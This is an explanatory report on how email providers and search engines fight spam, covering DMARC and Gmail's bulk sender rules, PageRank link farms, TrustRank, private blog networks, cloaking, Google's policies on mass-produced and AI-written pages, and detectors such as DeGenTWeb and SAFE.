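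Companies that use many outside services find this difficult. Each service may send newsletters, invoices or support tickets under its own domain until somebody sets up alignment. Slavin writes in *Google & Yahoo's Bulk Sender Mandate* that SPF also allows only ten DNS lookups per check, which the lists of outside services quickly use up. Slavin, whose company sells a remedy for this, describes firms that tightened their policy, saw their own mail bounce and went back to "none".

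### What a pass proves

A forger who registers shop-orders.example passes every check, because the message does come from that domain. Herr and Levine state that a DMARC pass shows only that the domain's owner authorised its use, and implies nothing about the value of the message or the owner. DMARC does not cover lookalike domains or the display name, which is the free text that many mail programs show beside or instead of the address.

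When SenderID, a domain check similar to SPF, came out in 2004, spammers used it more than legitimate senders did. They registered new domains and published the required records, which proved that their spam was not forged. Legitimate senders later adopted it too, and by 2007 almost 40% of non-spam mail complied with SenderID.

Slavin cites a more recent finding by the internet company Cloudflare that 89% of the messages it blocked as spam had correct SPF, DKIM or DMARC information. Cloudflare could count only the spam it caught, but the figure shows that a pass alone is weak evidence that a message is legitimate. Suppose 98% of legitimate mail also passes. In the naive Bayes filter, a pass would then have a likelihood ratio of about 0.9, which lowers 4:1 odds that a message is spam only to 3.6:1. A failure, which occurs in 11% of spam and 2% of legitimate mail, would have a ratio of 5.5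 and raise the same odds to 22:1.

A pass is useful mainly because it lets a provider attach a reputation to a name. The provider can judge a well-known shop by the mail it authorised, and the shop keeps its good record if it changes mailing company or IP address. Without authentication, anybody could exploit a user's decision to trust mail from the shop, and complaints about forgeries could count against it. A spammer can prove ownership of a domain registered this morning, but that domain has no record of sending wanted mail. Signed records of origin for images and video have the same limitation, since a valid signature identifies a signer who may still be lying.

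Spammers also exploit other senders' good reputations. Slavin describes spammers who break into customers' accounts at reputable mailing companies and send from servers that filters already trust. Others look for SPF records that still authorise a domain whose owner has let it lapse. The record for one old sweepstakes domain included two such domains, and the attackers who took them over could send authenticated mail as the sweepstakes domain.

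### From voluntary standards to compulsory ones

Domain owners were slow to adopt these standards voluntarily. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025) compares surveys of the million most popular websites. The share using SPF rose from 36.7% in 2014 to 73.6% in 2020, and the share using DMARC rose from 0.5% in 2014 to only 5.1% in 2018.

Authentication was much more common when measured by volume, because large senders account for so much of the mail. Around the end of 2013, 91.4% of the non-spam mail sent to Gmail users came from authenticated senders, according to Google figures in TechRadar's *Security measures successfully reducing online spam and phishing*. But a rule that rejected all unauthenticated mail would have blocked the other 8.6% of non-spam mail, far too much for a mail provider. Receivers could not require authentication until more senders had adopted it, and senders had little reason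 to hurry while receivers still accepted unauthenticated mail.

Adoption was faster when it was compulsory. In 2017 the US government ordered its civilian agencies to adopt SPF, DKIM and DMARC within a year and to move to "reject", the strictest DMARC policy. *The Coverage Gap* (2026) reports that the share of agencies using DMARC rose from about 14% to over 91% within 18 months.

Google had no such authority over senders, but it controlled access to Gmail's users. In 2022 it began to require some form of authentication for all mail sent to Gmail. The number of unauthenticated messages users received then fell by 75%, according to *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* by Kumaran (2023), who manages Gmail's security products. The same post announced stricter rules for bulk senders from February 2024, which Yahoo also adopted.

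Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* defines a bulk sender as one that sends close to 5,000 or more messages to personal Gmail accounts within 24 hours, counting all mail from the same main domain. Bulk senders must set up both SPF and DKIM, align at least one of them with the From line, and publish a DMARC policy, which can be set to "none". Their marketing mail must let recipients unsubscribe with one click.

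Under the rules, bulk senders should also keep the share of their mail that users report as spam below 0.1% and never let it reach 0.3%, which is about 15 complaints for a mailing of 5,000. Delivery already suffers above 0.1%. A sender above 0.3% also loses access to Google's help with delivery problems until the rate has stayed below that level for seven days in a row. The complaint limit deals with spammers who have authenticated domains, because complaints about their mail now count against the domain. It would do little against an influence campaign that mails false stories to willing subscribers.

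In October 2024 Kumaran gave the first results to a Forbes journalist. *Google Confirms New Gmail Security Boost For 2.5 Billion Users* (Winder, 2024) reports that unauthenticated messages to Gmail users had fallen by 65%, a drop of 265 billion, and that 50% more bulk senders were following good security practice. If the 65% and the 265 billion cover the same period, the number of unauthenticated messages fell from about 408 billion to 143 billion.

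These figures measure unauthenticated mail, not spam. The count falls when a shop publishes its missing authentication records, even if it sends as many newsletters as before, and when a spammer authenticates a new domain. Kumaran said in 2023 that Gmail blocks nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day. At that rate, the 265 billion messages would equal only about 5% of the unwanted mail Gmail blocks in a year, even if all of them had been spam.

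Scam reports come closer to measuring harm. Gmail users reported 35% fewer scams in their inboxes in the first month of the 2024 holiday season than a year earlier (Wen, 2024, *Email scams surge over the holiday*). Slavin lists this drop as a result of the sender rules, but Wen, a product manager at Google, credits new security features, including AI models. The rules may have helped those features by making a failed check more informative, but neither source separates the two effects.

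Many senders also did the minimum. In the first 60 days of 2024, 2.5 million domains added authentication or DMARC records, according to Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*. Valimail, which sells DMARC services, found that most e-mail marketers chose a DMARC policy of "none" and did not request reports. This satisfied Google, but receivers had no instruction to stop forgeries and domain owners were not told about them. Some owners withdraw their policies altogether. Hundreds of thousands of the policies that first appeared in the first half of 2023 were gone by December.

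On 14 August 2026, researchers at the security company Palisade checked 99,300 of the most popular web domains. Chenard reports in *What 99,300 Domains Reveal About Email Authentication and DNS Resilience* that 58.1% had a DMARC policy, and that 64% of these policies asked receivers to quarantine or reject mail that failed the DMARC check. So only about 37% of the domains asked receivers to act on forged mail.

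Enforcement has become stricter since 2024. Google began with temporary errors and gradual rejection to give senders time to fix their settings. Microsoft introduced similar rules for its consumer mail services on 5 May 2025, according to TechnologyChecker's *DMARC Adoption Statistics Q3 2026*. In November 2025 Google stepped up its enforcement, including permanent rejections, and Suped, a company that sells e-mail authentication services, still described this enforcement as current in October 2026. In the third quarter of 2026, 5.26% of the messages Cloudflare scanned came from domains without a policy, down from 6.54% a year earlier, according to TechnologyChecker.

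### Large providers and small senders

Nearly all bulk senders need to reach Gmail's users, so Google can in effect set the rules they follow. *Agentic AI* objects that decisions about who may reach an inbox have moved from public forums to a handful of companies. Volunteers ran early blocklists such as Spamhaus and SpamCop under fairly transparent criteria, and blocked senders could contest a listing. The large providers do not tell senders why a message failed to arrive. M3AAWG, the main industry forum for delivery standards, restricts its membership and keeps its proceedings private. Smaller and independent senders therefore face barriers that they often cannot identify.

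Google's rules can also hurt occasional senders. Google permanently classifies a charity as a bulk sender if it emails 5,000 Gmail users on even one day.

Kumaran answers that Google built the requirements on open standards, so everyone who uses e-mail benefits once senders adopt them. Google's stricter rules don't apply to senders below the volume threshold, and its error codes identify the missing requirement, such as a failed SPF check or a From line that is not aligned. Authentication can protect a small sender that shares an IP address with strangers, because a provider can judge the mail by the sender's own domain. *Agentic AI* accepts that filtering improved substantially for ordinary users as the large providers took over, but it does not settle whether the improvement required shutting out public challenge.

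That answer is convincing for authentication but weak for reputation. A small sender can publish its DNS records and test whether they work, but it cannot see why a provider distrusts its new domain, and it sends too little mail to build a good record quickly. Providers have a reason to keep some of this secret, since a spammer could use detailed explanations to test a filter. But an appeals procedure, which the volunteer blocklists managed to offer, would reveal much less than a published score.

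## Ranking pages by their links, and the trade in links

Mail providers build a sender's reputation from their users' complaints. Search engines have no such record for most web pages, so Google's founders, Brin and Page, worked out a page's reputation from the links between pages. Their method, PageRank, counts a link as an endorsement and gives it more weight if the linking page is itself strongly endorsed.

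### PageRank and the link farm

On a web of N pages, PageRank calculates:

score of a page = (1 − d)/N + d × the sum, over all pages linking to it, of (that page's score ÷ its number of links)

The usual value of d, 0.85, corresponds to a reader who follows a random link 85% of the time and jumps to a random page the other 15%. The more often this reader visits a page, the higher its score. The first term comes from the jumps, and every page receives it, even one with no links to it. The second term comes from links, and each page divides the score it passes on equally among the pages it links to. Since the scores depend on one another, the search engine starts from rough values and repeats the calculation until the ranking settles.

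A page with no incoming links scores the minimum, 0.15/N. Suppose a spammer creates a link farm of 100 such pages, each with a single link, to the spammer's shop. Each farm page passes on 0.85 × 0.15/N. Adding 100 of these contributions to the shop's own minimum gives 0.15/N × (1 + 85), or 86 times the minimum. The average score on the web cannot exceed 1/N, so the shop now scores at least 12.9 times the average without a link from anyone else. If the shop also links back to all 100 farm pages, some of its score returns to it through them, and its total rises further.

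| Links to the shop | Shop's score, in multiples of the minimum |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| 100 farm pages | 86 |
| 100 farm pages, with links back from the shop | 310 |
| 1,000 farm pages | 851 |
| One page that scores 10,000 times the minimum and has 100 links | 86 |

PageRank was better than counting links. A simple count would score the farm at 100 and the single link from a prominent page at 1, but PageRank gives them equal weight. However, a program can write the farm's 100 pages in minutes, while a prominent page may take years to build.

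The farm works because every page gets a small score merely for existing, so a spammer's total grows in proportion to the number of pages they create. Any signal that adds up many small contributions has this weakness if the contributions take almost no effort to make. Likes and shares usually take very little, and so does having several hundred accounts repeat a story about a closed polling station. Giving each account less weight only slows the operator, who can open more accounts.

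### TrustRank

By 2003 spammers were getting sites near the top of real rankings. In *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004) grouped several billion pages from the index of the search engine AltaVista into 31 million sites. They sorted the sites by PageRank into 20 groups and checked a sample from each by hand. The second group held the sites ranked 87th to 751st, and almost 20% of the sampled sites they could classify were spam.

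TrustRank, their remedy, changes the first term of the formula. PageRank shares that 15% among all pages, but TrustRank gives it only to a small set of seed sites that a person has checked. All other sites start from zero and can gain trust only through a chain of links that begins at a seed. Trust shrinks along the chain because each site passes on only 85% of its trust, split among the sites it links to. The method assumes that good sites rarely link to bad ones.

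Under TrustRank, the 100-page farm adds nothing to the shop's score, because all its pages score zero. A spammer who gets one link from a trusted site can still amplify that trust by having the shop and the farm link to each other. But with d at 0.85, this multiplies the trust from outside by at most 3.6, however many pages the farm has.

To choose seeds, the researchers looked for sites from which a reader could reach many others by following links. Many of the top candidates were spam, because some spammers had copied an entire web directory. The researchers therefore dropped sites that no major directory listed, inspected 1,250 of the rest and kept 178. Each had an identifiable owner, such as a government body, a university or a company, which made the site less likely to deteriorate.

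The top five TrustRank groups contained virtually no spam, and spam sites in the second PageRank group ranked an average of seven groups lower under TrustRank. TrustRank was much less useful further down the ranking. The top ten groups held only 55% of the good sites in the sample, and 14% of the sites in those groups were spam, compared with 18% of the whole sample. More than 13 million of the 31 million sites had no incoming links, so new legitimate sites scored zero along with spam sites. New mail domains have a similar problem.

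Hand-checking was also limited by the abilities of the person doing it. Gyöngyi personally judged a sample of 1,000 sites after watching a search company's experts at work, and could not classify 43 of them, mostly East Asian sites with no English translation.

The researchers already knew two ways for a spammer to get links from trusted sites. One was to post them on a message board that nobody moderated. The other was to build a "honey pot", a set of useful pages (such as copies of Unix documentation) with hidden links to spam. Other people linked to these pages and unknowingly passed trust to the spam.

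### Comment spam and the nofollow tag

Blogs gave spammers millions of new places to post links. Google's *Preventing comment spam* (2005) quotes a typical comment, "Visit my discount pharmaceuticals site", and offers blog owners a tag, rel="nofollow", for links that visitors leave. Readers can still click a tagged link, but Google gives it no credit when ranking pages.

Willison (2005), in *rel="nofollow"*, was optimistic that the tag could help if the main blog software adopted it. But he also reported that the web developer Mark Pilgrim expected spammers to carry on anyway, in case they hit an undefended site.

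Pilgrim was right. For *Purchased Fame* (2019), a study of the trade in links, Van Goethem, Miramirkhani and colleagues collected pages in September 2017 and found that comment spam still contained a very large number of nofollow links. Spammers were posting where Google had offered them no credit for 12 years. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Nofollow Link Attribute Didn't Help Improve Blog Comments; Sorry* (2019) reports that Google had turned off comments on its own blog by January 2019.

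The nofollow tag removed the ranking benefit of comment links on sites that used it, but posting a comment took spammers so little effort that they had no reason to find out which sites those were. The tag protected search rankings better than it protected the people who had to read and delete the comments. Similarly, if a social network stops fake accounts from influencing its recommendations, those accounts could still fill up the replies.

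### Penguin and sabotage by bad links

In April 2012 Google launched an update, later known as Penguin, that lowered the rankings of sites the company believed were spamming. Google's *Another step to reward high-quality sites* (2012) gives the example of a page of text that software had reworded beyond recognition, with links unrelated to the words around them. The update noticeably changed about 3.1% of searches in English and 5% in Polish, one of the more heavily spammed languages. Google kept the signals used in the update secret so that spammers could not exploit them.

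Penguin made buying links riskier, because a buyer could lose the ranking of a whole site as well as the price of the links. Google refreshed the list of affected sites only occasionally, so a site stayed demoted until the next refresh even if its owner had cleaned it up. Sites that Penguin demoted in 2014 waited nearly two years, according to Search Engine Land's *Google updates Penguin, says it now runs in real time*.

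Penalties also gave businesses a way to harm their competitors. Site owners can't control who links to them, so a shop could buy obviously bad links to a rival's site and wait for Google to demote it. The trade calls this "negative SEO", after search engine optimization, the work of improving a site's rank. In 2013 Google uncovered a link network named Anglo Rank and penalised its customers as well as its own sites. Van Goethem and colleagues point out that anyone could have used such a network to damage a competitor.

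Google had introduced a partial remedy in October 2012. Google's *A new tool to disavow links* (2012) explains that an owner could upload a text file listing pages, or entire domains, whose links Google should ignore. Google offered the tool to owners who thought "low-quality links you do not control" were harming them (quoted in The Next Web's *Google's Disavow Links tool lets site masters ask to exclude low-quality links*, 2012). Google thus came close to admitting that sabotage could work, but it also said that it built its algorithms to prevent sabotage and that the vast majority of owners need not worry (quoted on the forum WebmasterWorld, 2012). The tool left most of the work to the victim, who had to notice the attack and separate the bad links from the good ones.

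*Penguin is now part of our core algorithm* (Illyes, 2016) reports that in September 2016 Google changed Penguin to run continuously and to devalue spam instead of affecting the ranking of the whole site. Later updates also focused on cancelling bad links. In December 2022 Google announced that SpamBrain, its AI-based spam detection system, could identify both sites that bought links and sites that existed to pass them on (Google, 2022). Google then removed any credit the links had given.

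If Google ignores a bad link instead of penalizing the site it points to, a saboteur who buys one for a rival wastes the money. But a shop that buys one for itself loses only the price and can try another seller. Google therefore gave up some deterrence to protect innocent sites, which seems the better choice when a search engine cannot tell who paid for a link. A social network faces the same choice when it finds fake accounts promoting a politician, because the politician's opponents may have bought them.

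Some deterrence remains. Taylor (2026), in *Are We Repeating History & Risking Backlink Penalties Again?*, argues that Google never stopped penalising link manipulation. A site that loses credit from bought links may also fall in the ranking, even without a separate penalty.

### Buying links from a private blog network

As crude link farms became easier to detect, sellers built private blog networks, which are groups of sites that one seller controls and disguises as ordinary blogs. For each customer, the seller publishes articles of several hundred words on some of the sites, each linking to the customer's site. Some sellers pay writers, while others use software to reword existing text.

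To test the trade in links, Van Goethem and colleagues registered 12 expired domains, restored each site from an archived copy and left it unchanged for at least four months. They then bought one link package for each site, at prices from $6 to $86, and tracked the sites' positions in Google and Bing for 90 days. The cheapest packages consisted mostly of links in fake user profiles. One $6 package provided 26 links on university and government sites, the kinds of site that TrustRank's designers had favoured as seeds.

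On Google, the four most expensive link packages brought no apparent improvement, and two of the sites that received them fell in the rankings. On Bing, four of the 12 sites rose from outside the top 50 to first place for a relevant search. The links for one of those four cost $6. Another, whose links cost $59, fell on Google, so the same links could hurt a site on one search engine and take it to the top of another. These results show why customers might keep buying links, but with only 12 sites and no comparison group, the experiment cannot show how often bought links work.

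The researchers also built a detector for the networks. Very few sites belong to one, so a random search would have produced mostly false alarms. They started from 50 sites that had linked to their own test sites, followed the other links on those sites to find possible customers, and then looked for more sites linking to the same customers. They labelled the first round of sites by hand, and a second round produced 52,777 sites to classify.

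The first version of the detector mainly examined the pages, such as how similar they looked and how many words each link contained. It caught 73.8% of the network sites in a labelled test set, with a precision of 87.7%. A second version examined which sites linked to the same likely customers, and raised both figures to more than 98%. Sellers can redesign their pages, but they have to link to their customers, and each customer needs links from several sites. To hide this pattern, a seller would need many more sites, which would raise its costs, or many links to unrelated sites, which would make the links it sells less valuable.

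The detector flagged 3,552 of the 52,777 sites. The researchers checked a tenth of the results by hand and found that 1.7% of the flagged sites were mistakes, which implies a false positive rate of about 0.12%. Even that would be too high for a search of the whole web. If one site in 1,000 belonged to a network and the error rates stayed the same, then among a million random sites the detector would catch about 980 network sites and wrongly flag about 1,200 others. The sellers also hadn't yet had a chance to respond to this detector.

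Shared customers also revealed who was working together. One seller had spread 103 sites over 50 IP addresses, and more than half of the network sites hid their owners' registration details. But when the researchers connected every pair of sites that shared at least 12 customers, 64% of the network sites fell into 108 clusters, the largest with 540 sites. Investigators could similarly look for influence campaigns by connecting accounts that repeatedly promote the same obscure pages. This would work less well if the campaign promoted stories that many genuine users were also sharing.

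### Expired domains and hacked sites

A seller can save years of work by buying a lapsed domain. Sites that linked to the old owner often leave their links in place, so the new owner inherits the reputation. In the 2019 study, 78% of the network sites appeared to have had an earlier owner, compared with 48% of the other sites. Both figures are upper limits, because any change in the registration details counted as a change of owner. Spammers exploited the same weakness in e-mail by taking over lapsed domains in SPF records.

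Other spammers break into reputable sites and plant links there, so they benefit from the site's current reputation without buying the domain. A hand-checked list of trusted sites cannot prevent this, because the site was legitimate when someone checked it.

A good reputation can also hide what a buyer intends to do next. Van Goethem and colleagues recorded 25,271 domains receiving network links over 35 days, and 1,081 of them later turned malicious, an average of 138 days after the links appeared. A check at the time of purchase would have found nothing harmful on these sites, so a defender would have needed to keep checking them after they gained rank.

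Reputation that is hard to earn resisted manipulation better than counts of endorsements, and the sellers' spending is good evidence of this. In the link-farm calculation, 100 empty pages are enough. A blog network needs domains with a history, articles around the links and varied hosting. The researchers estimated that this cost one large seller about $20 a month per site. Search engines had made manipulation more expensive, but not enough to end it. That seller's cheapest package cost $49 and included at least ten links, so a link cost less than $5. The researchers estimated the seller's profit at about $140,000 a month, assuming that every new customer they identified had bought the cheapest package.

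Google acted against private blog networks in 2014, but Search Engine Watch's *How featured snippets can be manipulated by private blog networks* argues that removing even 90% of them would have left tens of thousands running. In March 2024 Google added a rule against buying expired domains to boost low-quality content, according to Search Engine Land's *Google algorithm updates*. That timeline lists one spam update in 2025 and another in March 2026. Southern (2026), in *Google Begins Rolling Out The June 2026 Spam Update*, reported the year's second update in June, and Google released more in August and September. These updates cover other kinds of spam as well as links, and they can hit the wrong sites. Schwartz (2026), in *Google August 2026 Spam Update Is Rolling Out*, warned of possible "collateral damage".

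## Mass-produced and disguised pages in search results

Search engines rank pages by their contents as well as by the links pointing to them, and a page's owner controls its contents completely. Spammers exploit this by showing the search engine a page that visitors never see, or by publishing thousands of pages with little useful content, hoping some will match what people search for.

### Cloaking

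Google defines cloaking as showing users and search engines different content to manipulate rankings and mislead users. Cloaking is possible because a search engine reads the web through a crawler, a program that requests pages and stores copies. Each request includes the sender's IP address, the type of browser and often the page the visitor came from, and a cloaking site uses this information to decide what to send. Google's crawler might receive an article on the history of watchmaking, while a person who clicks on the search result gets a shop selling counterfeit watches.

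A search engine can detect a disguised page by requesting the same address twice, once openly and once posing as an ordinary visitor, and comparing the results. It has to imitate visitors closely, because some sites show their hidden shop only to phones or to people arriving from a search. The comparison also has to allow for innocent differences, since news sites change their headlines all day and many sites show each visitor different advertisements.

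Invernizzi and colleagues built such a system for *Cloak of Visibility* (2016), after examining ten cloaking services sold on underground markets. They obtained lists of more than 50 million IP addresses linked to search engines and security companies, which cloaking sites could use to recognise a crawler. Their system correctly classified 95.5% of 94,946 labelled web addresses, with a false positive rate of 0.9%. They then ran it on 135,577 web addresses taken from search results and advertisements for risky terms, such as luxury goods and weight-loss supplements. It found cloaking in 11.7% of the search results and 4.9% of the advertisements. False positives could account for less than one percentage point of either figure. Ordinary searches probably turn up far less cloaking than searches for these risky terms.

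The operator of an influence campaign could also cloak, by sending a blank page to fact-checkers' known addresses and a false story to everybody else. Requesting the page from one of those addresses and again from an unknown address would expose the difference. But this comparison can't detect a false story that the operator shows to everyone.

### Content farms, Panda and SpamBrain

Mass production works because people search for so many different things. Suppose a spammer writes a template for "best [trade] in [town]" and fills it in for 20 trades and 10,000 towns. Hardly anyone searches for a given combination, so few other pages compete for it. Even if each of the 200,000 pages gets only two visits a month, the site can show advertisements on 400,000 visits a month.

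In the late 2000s, businesses known as content farms used human writers to mass-produce pages for search results. Roth's *The Answer Factory* (2009), in the magazine *Wired*, describes how Demand Media chose topics with software that analysed search and advertising data. The company published about 4,000 articles and videos a day and paid writers around $15 an article. Checks for copied or computer-generated text would not have caught these articles.

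Google responded in February 2011 with an update later known as Panda, which could lower the ranking of a whole site if much of its content was poor. The update noticeably changed the results of 11.8% of searches in the United States, according to Google engineers Singhal and Cutts, who announced it in *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011). They told *Wired* that Google had asked outside raters questions such as whether they would trust a site with their credit card. Its engineers then looked for signals that separated the sites the raters trusted from the others.

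Google could also check the Panda update against the sites that users had blocked with a Chrome extension, because it had not used those blocks to design the update. Panda demoted 84% of the several dozen domains that users blocked most. This is good evidence that it found pages people disliked, but not that it would catch false stories people believe.

SpamBrain, which Google later used against bought links, has operated since 2018, though Google did not reveal its name until April 2022. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's 2021 Web Spam Report* (2022) says Google announced that in 2021 it identified about six times as many spam sites, while hacked sites carrying spam fell by 70% and gibberish on platforms that host other people's pages fell by 75%. The number of spam sites identified could rise because detection improved or because spammers built more sites, so it doesn't show how much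 spam remained.

### Why Google did not ban AI-written text

Google's older rule covered "automatically-generated content" and treated automation as spam if its main purpose was to manipulate rankings. The 2024 policy on scaled content abuse kept the purpose test but dropped the reference to automation.

Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) gives a practical reason for the change. Spammers' methods had become more sophisticated, and it was not always clear whether automation alone had produced a poor page. Under the old wording, a spammer could have argued that an editor had touched up every article, but the new wording applies regardless of human editing.

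A ban on AI text would also have penalized a plumber who used a chatbot to write a page about boiler repairs, while allowing a content farm to pay people to write 4,000 useless articles a day. To enforce it, Google would have needed a detector that worked on every new model. Under the test of purpose, Google instead has to infer motives from signs such as volume, repetition and lack of original material.

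The policy does not fit many influence campaigns well. It would apply to an operator who fills the index with thousands of near-identical stories about closed polling stations, but probably not to one who publishes a single, carefully written false story.

### Publishers that rent out their reputation

Some spammers paid to put pages on other people's sites instead of building their own, a practice the search industry calls "parasite SEO". A coupon company, for example, could get its pages ranked by using the good reputation a newspaper's domain had earned over decades of reporting. The expired-domain trade exploits a previous owner's reputation, but in parasite SEO the owner is still in business and takes a share of the revenue.

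Google's first rule against "site reputation abuse", which took effect in May 2024, applied to outside pages published with little or no oversight by the host. A publisher could therefore keep its coupon pages if it was closely involved in producing them. Google then reviewed cases involving licensing agreements, partial ownership and services that supply content under the publisher's brand. In November, *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024) extended the rule to any outside content placed on a site to exploit its ranking, however closely the host was involved. Freelance articles and advertising aimed at a publication's regular readers remained acceptable. Moving banned pages to another section of the same site did not end the violation, and Google might treat the move as an attempt to evade the policy.

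Google can also act without finding that a site broke a rule. If a section of a site is very different from the rest, Google's systems can rank that section as though it were a separate site. The coupon pages then lose the advantage of being part of the newspaper's site.

Publishers objected mainly to manual actions, which are penalties that a human reviewer applies to a named site. They argued that sponsored sections and product reviews with paid links were normal sources of income for news organisations, and that Google could remove such pages from search almost overnight. Stanciuc's *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday* (2026) reports that the European Commission opened a case in November 2025 under the Digital Markets Act, which allows fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. medianet's *Google ändert Spam-Richtlinien nach Druck der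 EU-Kommission* (2026) adds that publishers accused Google of distorting competition by reducing their advertising income.

On 30 August 2026 Google stopped applying these manual demotions to searches made in the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein. It kept them everywhere else and continued to defend the policy. Rijo (2026), in *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30*, notes that the same page can now appear in search results in Berlin but not in Boston. Rijo also reports that mediation now follows a request for reconsideration.

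The dispute shows a drawback of rules based on purpose. They give the enforcer wide discretion, and in this case publishers also depended on the enforcer, Google, for readers. Outside mediation seems worth having even if most of Google's decisions were right. A social network that removed political pages for their presumed purpose would face the same objection, probably in a stronger form.

### Counting machine-written sites with DeGenTWeb

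Estimates of how much of the web comes from language models have often relied on detectors whose accuracy outsiders could not check. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) used an open detector, Binoculars, to look for sites that consist mostly of machine-written prose with little human input. Binoculars scores each text, and a low score suggests that a model wrote it.

Binoculars makes too many mistakes on single pages for this. If 5% of sites were machine-written and a detector wrongly flagged 1% of the others, about one in six flagged sites would be a mistake, even if the detector caught every machine-written site. On one benchmark, tightening the threshold to cut the false positive rate from 5% to 1% raised the miss rate from 20% to 27%.

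DeGenTWeb therefore classifies a site using 15 of its pages, since a person may write one page that scores like machine-generated text but is unlikely to write 15. It first extracts the main text and discards pages that are too short, are not continuous English prose or mostly repeat other pages on the site. Binoculars scores the remaining pages. DeGenTWeb then summarises the 15 scores as nine numbers, from the 10th percentile to the 90th, and a simple classifier uses these to classify the site.

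To train and test the classifier, the researchers used 10,000 sites archived in 2014, before modern language models, as examples of human writing. For the machine-written examples, they copied 1,172 of these sites and had a model replace the main text of every page. In at least nine out of ten trials, DeGenTWeb wrongly flagged no more than 0.12% of the human sites and missed no more than 1.5% of the machine-written ones. It missed slightly more of the sites made with two commercial website builders, 2.2% for Wix and 2.6% for B12.

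Both the filtering and the number of pages per site affected the error rates. With one page per site, they were 0.70% and 15.2%. With 15 pages but only a language filter, they were 1.7% and 13.7%. The classifier rarely misclassified sites that people had written and a model had only polished. One site it did misclassify hosts the Bible, which appears so often in training data that its wording resembles model output.

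At these error rates, if 5% of sites were machine-written, about one in 44 flagged sites would be flagged by mistake. The researchers then classified 117,069 sites from Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web, and 18,169 sites from Bing's results for 10,000 how-to searches.

| Sites examined | Share mostly machine-written |
|---|---|
| Common Crawl, first archived in late 2022 | 2.0% |
| Common Crawl, first archived in early 2025 | 25.0% |
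| Common Crawl, first archived in early 2026 | 20.9% |
| Common Crawl, whole sample, 2020 to July 2026 | 7.3% |
| Bing results, February to August 2025 | 13.6% |

The researchers dated each site by the oldest archived page in their sample, so the first three figures describe new sites, not the whole web. The 2026 figure is based on only 2,839 sites. The detector misses text from newer models, so the fall since early 2025 probably doesn't mean that people have gone back to writing their own pages.

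In September 2026, Wix overhauled its website builder. When He and Govindan generated 67 new sites with it, DeGenTWeb missed every one. It also missed all the test sites they made with several models released in 2026, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Pangram, a commercial detector, correctly classified all 1,320 pages in a comparison, half of them from the new Wix sites. But classifying 100,000 sites with Pangram would cost over $100,000, compared with about $300 with Binoculars. The researchers therefore treat their figures as lower bounds.

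Many of the machine-written sites relied on older tricks. About two thirds of those in Bing's results had an archived page from before 2023, and a third of these older sites had previously been unused or dormant. The domain CGS.org once belonged to a nonprofit centre for governmental studies and later hosted generic articles on subjects from weather to tattoos. In the Common Crawl sample, 32 identical-looking sites all linked to customers of a Russian network that sells links. Another 18 sites shared one advertising account, and each covered a narrow topic, such as eggs. Together they carried more than 290,000 posts, and every site credited its articles to a single invented author with an AI-generated portrait.

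DeGenTWeb did not check whether any of this text was true. Many of the sites belonged to ordinary businesses, such as plumbers and clinics, and had an appointment form and some machine-written articles. This supports Google's decision to judge pages by their purpose, since a ban on machine-written text enforced with such a detector would have punished these businesses while missing spammers who used the newest models.

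### What searchers see after an update

A page does little harm if nobody finds it, so its position in search results matters. *Is Google Getting Worse?* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2024) tracked the results of 7,392 product-review searches on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo for a year. Only a small share of product reviews on the web used affiliate links, which earn the site a commission on sales, but most of the reviews in the search results did. Pages that relied more on these links tended to have simpler text. Search engine updates removed some spam, but the improvement was mostly short-lived.

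That study ended in 2023, and it measured links and writing style, not whether a review gave good advice. Later searches by He and Govindan suggest that machine-written sites also rank well. On Bing, at least one appeared in the top ten results for 43.8% of their queries, and in the top 20 for 63.5%. The machine-written sites had a median position of 12, compared with 11 for the others, so Bing ranked them only slightly lower. The researchers did not run the same test on Google.

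Google's spam updates are improvements to its continuously running detection systems, such as SpamBrain. Google says a site that changes its practices may recover after those systems have observed it for some months. The March 2026 update took less than 20 hours and did not target links or site reputation abuse, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google March 2026 Spam Update Unleashed (& Finished)* (2026). Southern's *Google Completes September 2026 Spam Update After Nearly 14 Days* (2026) reports that the September update took nearly 14 days, longer than the year's other three.

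The August update seems to have hit mass-produced pages. GSQi's *Google's August 2026 Spam Update* (2026), a consultant's collection of cases, includes sites with AI-written articles, pages generated from templates and thin pages built around affiliate links. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Confirms Search Spam Team Is Fighting & Well Resourced* reports that SE Ranking, which tracks search positions, recorded an 82% increase in pages dropping out of the top 100. That figure measures how much the rankings moved, and some of the pages that dropped out may have been legitimate.

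A columnist in Search Engine Journal argues that Google is losing to spam because expensive AI products have drawn investment away from fighting it. When asked whether the spam team was still well resourced, Rajan Patel of Google replied, "Yes it is." Neither statement includes figures that would settle the matter, and outside measurements cover only some kinds of search.

### Judging groups of channels with SAFE

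Video spammers can now use AI to make every copy of a video different, so matching copies no longer finds them all. *The Synthetic Gap*, a short Google paper by Mathur, Zhao and colleagues, describes a system for investigating such spam called SAFE, the Scaled Abuse Forensics Examiner. The trade press picked up the paper in September 2026. SAFE starts from a group of channels that may belong together, rather than a single video, and tries to establish whether one operator is running them.

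Several AI agents divide up the work. One looks for repeated scripts, other traces of automated production, and violations of the platform's rules. A second examines the channels' devices, networks and upload times. In the paper's example, every channel uses the same operating system version and uploads within the same five seconds. A third studies how the channels are connected. A coordinating agent then checks the others' findings and decides whether the group looks like an organised operation or ordinary activity.

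The paper reports that early use shortened investigations, but gives no figures. In *Google's SAFE uses 4 AI agents to investigate YouTube slop networks*, Rijo (2026) dates the file to 28 May 2026 and notes that it never mentions Google Search. Some coverage had linked SAFE to the September spam update, but in *Google uses AI to hunt video spam through upload times*, Vennick (2026) found no confirmation that SAFE operates in search.

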